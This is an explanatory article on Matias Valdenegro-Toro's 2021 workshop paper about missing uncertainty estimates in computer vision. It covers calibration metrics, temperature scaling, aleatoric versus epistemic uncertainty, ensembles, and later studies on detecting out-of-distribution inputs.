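# Matias Valdenegro-Toro's "I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing"

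## The paper, its demand and its survey of applications

*I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021) is a ten-page paper by the Chilean computer scientist Matias Valdenegro-Toro about computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. He argues that most applied vision systems, perhaps all of them, do not properly estimate how unreliable they are on a given image. He considers this especially problematic when the systems make high-stakes decisions about people, and he wants developers to switch to methods that provide the estimate. The title adapts Darth Vader's line "I find your lack of faith disturbing" from the first *Star Wars* film.

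Valdenegro-Toro wrote the paper at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Bremen, where he worked from 2018 until January 2022. According to his *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he has a background in software and robotics, including a doctorate from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh on finding marine debris in sonar images. He is now an assistant professor of machine learning at the University of Groningen. On his staff page there, *M.A. (Matias) Valdenegro Toro, Dr*, he describes his research as building models that can answer "I don't know".

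The paper appeared at the LatinX in Computer Vision Research workshop, a side event of CVPR, the field's leading conference, which took place online in June 2021. In *Enhancing safety in Computer Vision*, DFKI describes the workshop series as a way to give visibility to Latin American researchers. The proceedings, which the Computer Vision Foundation lists under *LatinX in CV Research* (2021), contain ten papers, mostly on new techniques. Valdenegro-Toro's paper is instead an argument about how other people build applications, supported by a survey.

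### From an image to a confidence

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on labelled examples. A network that sorts photographs into dogs and cats takes in pixel values and outputs one raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat" become roughly 88% dog and 12% cat. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is its confidence, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

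If the photograph shows a horse, the network still computes two scores, and the softmax still divides 100% between dog and cat. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. Scores of −8 and −10 give the same 88% as scores of 2 and 0, so an image that scores very low on both classes can get the same confidence as a clear picture of a dog. In the talk *Uncertainty Quantification in Computer Vision and Robotics* (2021), given in Cologne a month before the conference, Valdenegro-Toro used a dogs-and-cats model to ask which output probabilities would even make sense for images outside its two classes. For this model, a horse is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one from a different distribution than the training data.

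Whether to trust the 88% depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. In the standard example, from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration can only be measured over a batch of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. It also depends on the kind of images, so a model that is well calibrated on family snapshots may be poorly calibrated on security camera footage shot at night.

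The paper's argument depends on separating two causes of uncertainty about an image. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, helped popularize this distinction in machine learning. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A blurred photograph of a distant animal may not hold enough detail for anyone to tell whether it is a dog or a cat, and collecting more blurred photographs would not restore that detail. In Kendall and Gal's street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty is higher along the outlines of objects and for objects far from the camera.

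Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model. A classifier trained on no pictures of hairless cats may misclassify even a sharp picture of one, and adding a few hundred labelled examples to the training set would probably fix this. Kendall and Gal show a similar failure, in which their network fails to segment a footpath and epistemic uncertainty, but not aleatoric uncertainty, is raised there.

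Kendall and Gal's paper only partly supports Valdenegro-Toro's position. They observe that the large datasets common in vision already remove most epistemic uncertainty, so modelling aleatoric uncertainty is often more effective. They add that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify examples from outside the training data. The two positions are compatible because a large training set reduces epistemic uncertainty about images that resemble it, while Valdenegro-Toro is worried about images that don't.

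Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) later proved that this definition conflicts with the field's usual way of measuring it. The proof uses a small example in which a hidden coin flip decides the correct label at place B, but all the training data comes from place A, where the labels are unrelated coin flips. No amount of data from A reveals anything about the hidden coin, while a single labelled observation at B reveals it completely. Under the usual measure, the uncertainty about B is entirely epistemic, yet more training data from A never reduces it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty in two, according to whether more of the same data would remove it or only data from somewhere else. The hairless cats are close to the second case, since another million ordinary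 cats might reduce the uncertainty very little.

*Position* (2025), a critique of the aleatoric-epistemic split, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each of which gives a different answer with complete certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes replacing the split altogether. Valdenegro-Toro needs only a rougher notion, a number that goes up when an image is unlike anything in the training set. But a developer who takes "reducible by more data" literally could spend a lot of money collecting the wrong images.

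### "Only" calibrated epistemic uncertainty

The paper mainly demands that computer vision applications use "only" methods that produce calibrated epistemic uncertainty. The abstract words this more gently, as an attempt to "motivate the community" to adopt versions of their existing models that produce such uncertainty, with the goal of detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

The reasoning is roughly that an application in the world will sooner or later receive images unlike its training data. A standard classifier must still choose one of its classes, and may do so with high confidence. A person or a machine then acts on the answer. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty would rise on such images, so the system could abstain or call for help. Calibration would make the estimate interpretable, so a developer could set a sensible threshold for abstaining. Guo and colleagues describe how, when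 confidence is low, a self-driving car could rely more on its other sensors for braking, or a diagnostic system could hand the case to a doctor.

The most workable reading of "calibrated epistemic uncertainty" is that a model's confidence should take epistemic uncertainty into account and match the model's accuracy. The epistemic part cannot be checked separately, because calibration compares confidence with the share of correct answers, and that share reflects every source of error. In his Cologne slides, Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a scale for robot learning, by Sünderhauf and colleagues, that separates the two requirements. At level 0, a system treats every object as belonging to one of its training classes and gives uncalibrated scores. At level 1 it gives calibrated confidence, and at level 2 it reliably identifies objects of unknown classes. His demand would make level 1 the minimum,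 with the aim of reaching level 2.

Taken literally, the word "only" in this demand rules out any model without an uncertainty method, even if it is more accurate and the stakes are low. The demand also prescribes a kind of method rather than a result. A hospital could get some of the same protection by having a radiologist read every scan regardless of the model's output, or by putting a separate filter for unfamiliar images in front of an ordinary classifier. The case for the demand is much stronger where the system acts without a person checking each output and a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer. Most of Valdenegro-Toro's examples are of this sort, so a narrower rule would have served him nearly as well.

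Valdenegro-Toro lists three mistakes that developers make. The first is to use no uncertainty method and pass on a bare label or an unexamined softmax output. The second is to choose a method that cannot capture epistemic uncertainty. For example, Kendall and Gal describe a network that outputs a noise estimate with each answer. They point out that, with a single fixed set of weights, such a network captures noise in the data but not uncertainty about the model. The third mistake is to have an adequate uncertainty method but not act on its estimates, which is easy to overlook because the system appears to have everything it needs.

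### The sixteen applications

To show how common the problem is, Valdenegro-Toro compiled a table of sixteen applications and recorded whether each uses an uncertainty method. He picked the entries by hand and says he is concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions about people. The tasks include recognising faces, reading emotions from faces, estimating body poses, driving cars, tracking cells and detecting breast cancer. Fifteen have no uncertainty method. The breast cancer system uses an ensemble (several separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged), but only to improve accuracy, so none of the sixteen meets the paper's demand.

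The survey's criticism extends to Valdenegro-Toro's own earlier work. Its entry for emotion recognition is Arriaga, Plöger and Valdenegro (2017), *Real-time Convolutional Neural Networks for Emotion and Gender Classification*. That system detects faces and classifies gender and emotion in real time, with an accuracy of 96% for gender on one standard dataset and 66% for emotion on another. A model that misreads the emotion on about one face in three would clearly benefit from a usable confidence estimate. Emotion recognition also involves considerable aleatoric uncertainty. In his Cologne slides, Valdenegro-Toro showed faces that human labellers had assigned different emotions.

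Valdenegro-Toro calls the table a "meta-analysis" in the abstract, and a "small survey" and a "meta-review" elsewhere in the paper. "Small survey" is the accurate name. A meta-analysis usually gathers studies by a systematic search and pools their numerical results into a common estimate, and he does neither.

None of the sixteen applications surveyed meets the demand, but they were not drawn at random, so this result can't bound the share of all vision applications that do. Even in a random sample of sixteen, finding none would be compatible, at the conventional 95% level, with up to about 17% of all applications meeting the demand. That would comfortably support "most" in the abstract's claim that "most if not all" applications lack proper epistemic uncertainty, but not "all". Anyone looking for well-known systems without uncertainty methods will find plenty, and the table doesn't show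 how many counterexamples a wider search would have found.

Several entries are also not applications in the ordinary sense. The one for cell tracking is Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), *U-Net*, which introduced a network design for segmentation, the labelling of every pixel in an image. The paper reports results from public challenges, where no patient's treatment depended on the outcome. On two sets of microscope images of cultured cells, the network's average overlap with the human annotation was 92% and 77.5%, compared with 83% and 46% for the runners-up.

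*FaceNet* (2015), also a method, turns each face into a list of 128 numbers. The distance between two lists corresponds to how different the faces are, and FaceNet treats two pictures as showing the same person if that distance is below a threshold. This decision has no softmax confidence to calibrate, but it lacks an estimate of how far to trust the 128 numbers, for instance when the picture is dark or blurred.

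For body poses, the table lists *OpenPose* (2018). An earlier conference paper on the same method, *Realtime Multi-Person 2D Pose Estimation using Part Affinity Fields* (Cao, Simon and colleagues, 2016), offers as evidence first place in a public challenge, a better score on a second benchmark, and speed. For autonomous driving, the table gives the method as "Multiple" but cites only *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), a research paper from the chip maker NVIDIA about one system. That citation cannot show what any carmaker had installed by 2021.

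*U-Net*, *FaceNet* and the NVIDIA paper all appeared in 2015 or 2016. Kendall and Gal wrote in 2017 that epistemic uncertainty had traditionally been difficult to model in computer vision and that new tools had only now made it possible, so it seems a little unfair to fault the older papers for leaving it out. The criticism better fits people who were still building on those methods in 2021 without adding any estimate of uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro gave one likely reason in Cologne, which is that the Bayesian methods that capture epistemic uncertainty require a lot of computation.

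The method papers still matter, though, because developers build applications from what they release. Ronneberger and colleagues released their code and trained networks, and *OpenPose* is also a software library. If such a part comes without an uncertainty estimate, the next developer has to notice that it is missing and add one. *U-Net* even contains a small version of the third mistake. For a different task, the segmentation of neurons, Ronneberger and colleagues averaged the outputs for seven rotated copies of each image to get a better score. The spread among the seven outputs could have served as a rough warning of unstable predictions, but the benchmark scored only the average.

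The survey therefore supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes. Prominent vision methods, including some for tasks that closely concern people, became known for their accuracy and speed, and neither their developers nor the benchmarks required an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This justifies criticizing the field's habits, but the survey does not measure what share of deployed systems lack uncertainty estimates or how much harm results. A classifier with no uncertainty method may still be right nearly every time, and its confidence misleads people only to the extent that it differs from its accuracy.

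## Calibration: when a model's confidence can be believed

*I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* describes the reliability diagram, the standard tool for checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A developer runs the model on images with known labels and sorts its predictions into bins by confidence, for instance one bin for each tenth between 0 and 1. For each bin, the developer plots accuracy, the share of predictions that were right, against mean confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and underconfident in bins whose points fall above it.

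### From a diagram to a number

Suppose that 100 predictions fall into only two bins.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Low | 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The paper gives three ways to summarize the gaps in one number. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap, 0.15. The third, which the paper calls the calibration error (CE), is the unweighted sum of the gaps, 0.20.

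The ECE is the usual choice, and the CE is hard to recommend. If the developer split the high bin into two halves with the same gap, the CE would rise to 0.35 although the model had not changed. The CE and the MCE also give a nearly empty bin as much weight as a full one. One extra prediction, wrong at a confidence of 0.35, would raise the CE from 0.20 to 0.55 and the MCE from 0.15 to 0.35, but would leave the ECE at about 0.11. Guo and colleagues suggest the MCE for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters most, but this only makes sense if the worst bin holds enough predictions to estimate its gap reliably.

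The paper's printed formula for a bin's mean confidence adds up the confidences in the bin but mistakenly leaves out the division by their number, so the high bin would get a "mean" of 54 instead of 0.90. Guo and colleagues print the formula with the division. Valdenegro-Toro clearly intended it too, since he calls the quantity a mean and plots it against accuracy. The error doesn't affect the rest of his argument, but anyone who codes the formula as printed will get the wrong values.

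None of the three measures gives the direction of the error, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out. In the example, the model is overconfident in the high bin and underconfident in the low one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple signed measure borrowed from psychology, mean confidence minus accuracy over a whole set of questions. The example model scores 0.78 − 0.71, a net overconfidence of 0.07. A model can also have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. If this model reported a confidence of 0.71 for all 100 predictions, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence scores would not help anyone tell the correct predictions from the wrong ones.

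A developer who finds a gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy can often shrink it without retraining. Temperature scaling, proposed by Guo and colleagues, divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax. Scores of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat" normally give 88% dog. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 73%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 98%. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The developer picks the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images held back from training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

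Valdenegro-Toro says in one sentence that such corrections generally do not produce high-quality uncertainty. That is too dismissive for images like the training data. But temperature scaling divides every image's scores by the same number, so if a horse gets the same scores as a dog, both will get the same confidence at any temperature.

### What a single image can show

Valdenegro-Toro treats overconfidence as a property of a bin when he discusses reliability diagrams, but later defines it for single predictions when he discusses its consequences. He says the threshold varies with the task, but that any incorrect prediction with a confidence above 1/C, where C is the number of classes, can be considered overconfident.

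This definition counts practically every error as overconfident, because the largest of C probabilities that sum to one is never below 1/C, and equals 1/C only when all of them are equal. With 1,000 classes, a wrong answer given at 0.2% confidence would qualify. A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model makes some errors with high confidence. Of 100 predictions it makes at 75%, about 25 should be wrong.

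The same problem affects the paper's example images. Two of them show the output of Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects in a picture and traces their outlines. In one, it labels an okonomiyaki, a Japanese savoury pancake, as a bowl with 73% confidence and as a pizza with 78%. In the other, which Valdenegro-Toro had converted to greyscale, it labels plates of food as persons with 77% and 81% confidence. Even a calibrated model would get about one in four such predictions wrong, and an author looking for pictures of failures will choose from those. The images work better as examples of unfamiliar inputs than as evidence of miscalibration. COCO, the dataset this version of Mask R-CNN was trained on, has classes for pizza and bowl but none for okonomiyaki, and Valdenegro-Toro says that the greyscale image is probably out of distribution.

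The paper's opening figure is meant to show underconfidence. Google's commercial vision service finds eight items in a picture of food, with confidences between 60% and 67%, and Valdenegro-Toro says that these should be closer to 100%. If the detections were independent, a calibrated model with these confidences would get all eight right only about 2% of the time. So if all eight labels are right, the figure is slightly better evidence than the pancake. But detections in one photograph are far from independent, and this picture was not chosen at random either.

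His last example of this kind is a photograph of a dog that a detector scores as 44% dog and 61% carnivorous, which he finds "a bit strange from the human point of view". But every dog is a carnivore in the zoological sense, so the probability of "carnivore" has to be at least as high as that of "dog". The detector learned from Open Images, whose 600 object classes form a hierarchy from general to specific (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018, *The Open Images Dataset V4*). The 44% might still be too low for an obvious dog, but establishing that would again take many photographs of dogs.

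Other researchers have measured calibration in the kind of detector Valdenegro-Toro chose. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) tested a Mask R-CNN on pedestrians in street scenes from Frankfurt and found it overconfident at every level of confidence. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports overconfidence in Faster R-CNN, a related detector, on COCO. Valdenegro-Toro was therefore probably right that such detectors are overconfident, even though his images do not show it.

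### When people disagree about the label

All of these measures assume that each image has one correct label. The paper's main example of a task where this fails is emotion recognition, and its figure uses FER+, a dataset of small greyscale face pictures. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made the dataset by asking ten people to assign each face one of eight emotions, as described in *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*. They kept all the votes, so a face's label might be 60% fear and 40% surprise. They found that networks trained on the votes were over one percentage point more accurate than networks trained on the majority label. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, since the taggers earned very little per picture, but Barsoum and colleagues note that people often have opposite opinions of the same face.

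The figure, from Matin and Valdenegro-Toro's *Hey Human, If your Facial Emotions are Uncertain* (2020), compares an ordinary network with ensembles. The ensembles spread their probabilities over several emotions, which is closer to what the human taggers did. The 2020 paper attributes this spread mainly to aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity of the faces themselves, while the 2021 caption attributes it to "proper epistemic uncertainty". The earlier description seems better, because more labelled faces would not make an ambiguous expression clear.

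Second, the ECE got worse as Matin and Valdenegro-Toro added networks to the ensemble, whereas it usually improves on other datasets. The 2021 paper does not mention this. Matin and Valdenegro-Toro's explanation is that the ECE counts only one class per face as correct. Suppose six taggers voted for fear and four for surprise, making fear the majority label. A model that answers "fear" at 60% matches the taggers perfectly, but if it does this on many such faces, the ECE counts it as right every time at 60% confidence and records a gap of 0.40. The explanation is plausible, but the preferred method still did worse on the standard measure, and the case for it rests on how sensible its outputs look on the five most uncertain faces.

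In 2021, Valdenegro-Toro reasonably called for datasets that record how uncertain the human labellers were, models whose uncertainty is closer to what people expect, and better metrics. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one of several relevant studies from 2026, used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human votes for each of 10,000 small photographs. Tao, Luo and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to the majority labels, as is usual, then measured the ECE against labels drawn at random from the votes. For one network, the correction reduced the error only from 5.0% to 4.3%. Majority labels omit the disagreement among voters, so the fitted temperature is too low and the model stays too confident on ambiguous images.

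When Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to a single randomly chosen vote per image, the error fell to about 1.5%, the same as with all the votes. One vote can't show how ambiguous a particular image is, but over thousands of images the minority answers appear in roughly the right proportion. A developer who only wants to set a temperature can therefore use individual votes, as long as they haven't been replaced by the majority answer. Checking a model's probabilities on an individual face still requires the full distribution of votes.

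How much this matters depends on the task and the measure. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) made a similar comparison using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the human ones. Fitting to majority labels worsened the score by only 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H, but by an average of 0.079 on language tasks with more disagreement. The CIFAR-10H result is consistent with Tao and colleagues, whose Brier scores on that dataset also barely changed. Most CIFAR-10H photographs are clear to most people. Faces in FER+ are much more ambiguous, so the effect could well be larger there, but neither study tested FER+.

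*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) offers the most direct support for collecting human uncertainty. In the study, 480 people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each possible digit for pictures of handwritten and artificial numerals. Networks trained on these answers were better calibrated on the difficult pictures than networks trained on the majority answer from the same people, so the gain did not come merely from correcting wrong labels. The artificial numerals already had probabilities generated by a model, but people's most common answer differed from the model's in about a third of cases, so machine-made uncertainty labels would have been a poor substitute for human ones.

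### Are neural networks overconfident?

Valdenegro-Toro claims that softmax probabilities are generally uncalibrated and that networks often make overconfident errors. For both claims he relies on Guo and colleagues, who in 2017 compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. They attribute this to large networks eventually classifying almost all of their training images correctly, after which training can reduce the loss further only by raising confidence. They found that greater depth and width made calibration worse, as did some common training choices, but they did not claim to have proved the cause.

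*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), from the same month as the workshop, found that newer or more accurate image models no longer tended to be worse calibrated. Some of the best calibrated were Vision Transformers, which do not use convolutions, the small filters that slide across the image in most earlier vision networks.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found the opposite error, underconfidence, in newer models. They compared three established models with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 compared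 with 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. Six models are a small sample, and the newer ones differ from the older in design, training data and training method, so the study does not show what causes the underconfidence.

The paper's claim that softmax probabilities need checking still holds, because a developer cannot know in advance whether a new model will be overconfident or underconfident. Its claim about overconfidence holds for many networks in use in 2021, including the detectors it surveys, but not for neural networks in general. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still describes overconfidence as the usual direction of error.

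Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on two sets of new photographs and on 95 artificially degraded versions of ImageNet, with effects such as fog, blur and pixelation at five levels of severity. The older models became more overconfident as the images got worse. The newer models' ECE fell on the degraded images, but this was because their accuracy dropped faster than their confidence, which cancelled out some of the underconfidence they started with.

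Temperature scaling can upset this balance. A correction fitted to clean images makes an underconfident model more confident, which is a mistake on badly degraded images. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest severity and by 0.034 at the highest. The more elaborate corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern for some models of satellite images. Temperature scaling lowered one model's ECE by 0.017 at the mildest shift but raised it by 0.058 at the most severe, while it helped another model throughout. Valdenegro-Toro's low opinion of corrections after training is much more defensible on shifted images than on familiar ones.

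Hekler and colleagues got different results again when they adapted four of the models to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, one old and one new, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. When the researchers degraded the skin images, calibration error rose with classification error for every model, so the newer ones lost the unusual behaviour they had shown on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues think this behaviour came from extensive training on similar photographs and not from the models' design. A hospital therefore can't rely on a calibration result from ImageNet and has to measure the model's calibration on its own kind of scan.

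The broadest evidence on changed conditions comes from *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 420 models trained on eight tasks. It used real changes, such as a different mammography scanner, a different way of staining tissue samples or wildlife cameras in new places, instead of artificial ones. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. For single models, the most effective correction was to add a small number of unrelated pictures, in this case of textures, to the images used to fit the temperature.

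This last trick often made calibration worse on familiar images, so a developer may have to choose which conditions matter more. It also stopped helping when the researchers combined models into ensembles. For ensembles, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked better under changed conditions. Roschewitz and colleagues' results support Valdenegro-Toro's recommendation of ensembles. Their comparison did not include the other main method he wants developers to adopt, Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers.

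## Epistemic uncertainty and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary network predicts with the one set of weights that its training happened to produce. Many other sets would fit the training images about as well, and they may give different answers for an image unlike any of those. A Bayesian neural network takes all the plausible sets into account. In *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, Valdenegro-Toro writes its prediction as

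P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w) dw

where x is the image, y a class and w a set of weights. The formula takes the probability that a network with weights w gives to the class, multiplies it by the plausibility of those weights, and adds up the results over every possible w.

The notation P(w) is misleading because it conventionally stands for the prior, the plausibility of the weights before training. If the formula used the prior, the training images would not affect the prediction. Valdenegro-Toro says that the network learns this distribution in training, so he must mean the posterior, P(w | D), the plausibility of the weights given the training data D. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the training data under those weights. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2026), which he co-wrote with de Jong, Sburlea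 and colleagues, gives the formula with the posterior.

### Sampling a few networks

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so developers average the predictions of a few sampled networks. One way to sample them is with dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. Dropout sampling continues this after training, so each run on the same image gives a slightly different prediction. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) compared both methods in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*. For dropout sampling, they gave each value a one-in-four chance of being set to zero and averaged 20 runs per image. Their ensemble had five networks.

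In the 2021 paper, Valdenegro-Toro demonstrates the benefit by training networks on points from a noisy sine curve between −π and π, then testing them outside that range. An ordinary network was accurate inside the range but wrong outside it, and nothing in its output indicated the errors. In the ensemble, each network outputs a variance along with its prediction, and the combined variance grew sharply outside the range.

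That combined variance is the sum of an aleatoric part, which is the average of the networks' own variances, and an epistemic part, which is the variance among their predictions. If two networks predict heights of 1 and 3, each with a noise variance of 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

The demonstration depends on details of training. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori later tried a similar curve, with training points from 0 to 10 and test points up to 15. With the standard training objective, their ensemble showed low epistemic uncertainty beyond 10. Uncertainty rose there as hoped only with a modified objective that gives more weight to points with a large predicted variance. A curve is also an easy case, because the end of the training range is obvious. It is much less clear how far a photograph of a horse lies outside a training set of dog photographs, because they have fur, legs and grass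 in common.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual measure of a classifier's uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the classes. With two classes, it ranges from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. For an ensemble, the entropy of the members' averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' separate entropies counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the total minus this average counts as epistemic. Three cases for a two-member ensemble that classifies dogs and cats show how this works.

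| Member 1 (dog, cat) | Member 2 (dog, cat) | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average, so a developer who looked only at the final prediction could not tell them apart. The members' predictions conflict in one row, while in the other both members rate the image as ambiguous. The bottom row shows that the method misses errors the members share. If both classify a horse as a dog, the epistemic uncertainty is zero, as it would be for a real dog.

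De Jong and colleagues point out another problem with the split. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty must add up to the total, which cannot exceed 1 bit here, so an image with the maximum aleatoric uncertainty always has zero epistemic uncertainty. A badly blurred picture of an unknown animal therefore can't score high on both.

Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty already existed for common vision systems in 2021. The paper lists nine probabilistic versions of six detectors and segmenters. Six capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and three capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro judged them by their design, chiefly by whether they use distributions over weights or an ensemble, so the list doesn't show how good the estimates are. The only listed version of Mask R-CNN, the network in the misidentified pancake example, lacks epistemic uncertainty. Of the sixteen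 applications in his survey, only three name a network with a listed version that captures both kinds, and that network is Faster R-CNN. The developers of the other applications could still have built an ensemble, since that works with any network.

### Whether class confidence is enough

Valdenegro-Toro calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection the "final goal" of epistemic uncertainty and its most important application. He advises developers to test their models on it to learn the models' limits and to give users more information. To show why he thinks ordinary networks are inadequate, he includes a figure in which a segmentation network trained on street scenes processes a picture of a railway. Its entropy is high along the borders between regions, as it would be for a street scene, and low everywhere else, so the output doesn't indicate that the whole scene is unfamiliar.

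Valdenegro-Toro goes too far, however, when he says that class confidence cannot detect misclassified or OOD images. Both times he says this, he cites Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* reports nearly the opposite in its abstract, which says that correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than errors and OOD inputs, "allowing for their detection".

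Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Guessing gives 50%. They got 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 87% for CIFAR-100. When they mixed familiar images with OOD ones, such as letters, scenes and random noise, the AUROC was between 85% and 99%.

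Hendrycks and Gimpel do warn against taking a classifier's confidence at face value. Their digit classifier was 91% confident, on average, that pure noise was a digit. Its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually even more confident about real digits. The citation therefore supports Valdenegro-Toro's complaint that high confidence proves little, but not his claim that confidence is useless for detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered confidence as a baseline for other methods to beat, and he needed evidence that epistemic uncertainty beats it.

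Their tests were fairly easy, though. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran harder ones in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using 14 networks that sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then tested the networks on images of textures, species and objects outside those classes. On average, 66.5% of these unfamiliar images also passed. With each of three other scores computed from the same outputs, including entropy, more than 60% passed. Larger networks did better, but even the largest let through 56% of the unfamiliar objects, compared with 83% for a small one.

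These figures come from single networks that don't estimate epistemic uncertainty, so they mostly support Valdenegro-Toro's argument. A detector that misses two out of three unfamiliar images is a poor safeguard, even if its AUROC looks good.

### Uncertain about the label, or about the image?

Li and colleagues' main argument is much harder to reconcile with Valdenegro-Toro's position. They say that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels applies, whereas OOD detection is about whether the image comes from outside the training distribution. A network that separates cats from dogs learns only the features that distinguish the two. If an airplane has some of the features that mark a dog, the network may confidently classify it as a dog, although it looks nothing like one.

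They produced this failure with a small network trained on cars and trucks, which classified many pictures of dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. The opposite failure, high uncertainty on familiar inputs, is also common. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network has good reason to be unsure of the label. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only around 60%.

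Li and colleagues think epistemic uncertainty has the same defect. As a network sees more training images, fewer sets of weights remain plausible, and in the limit the sampled networks all agree, even on unfamiliar images. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty doesn't measure how unfamiliar an image is. To illustrate this, they trained a Bayesian last layer on a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final scores, to classify images as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As they added training data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

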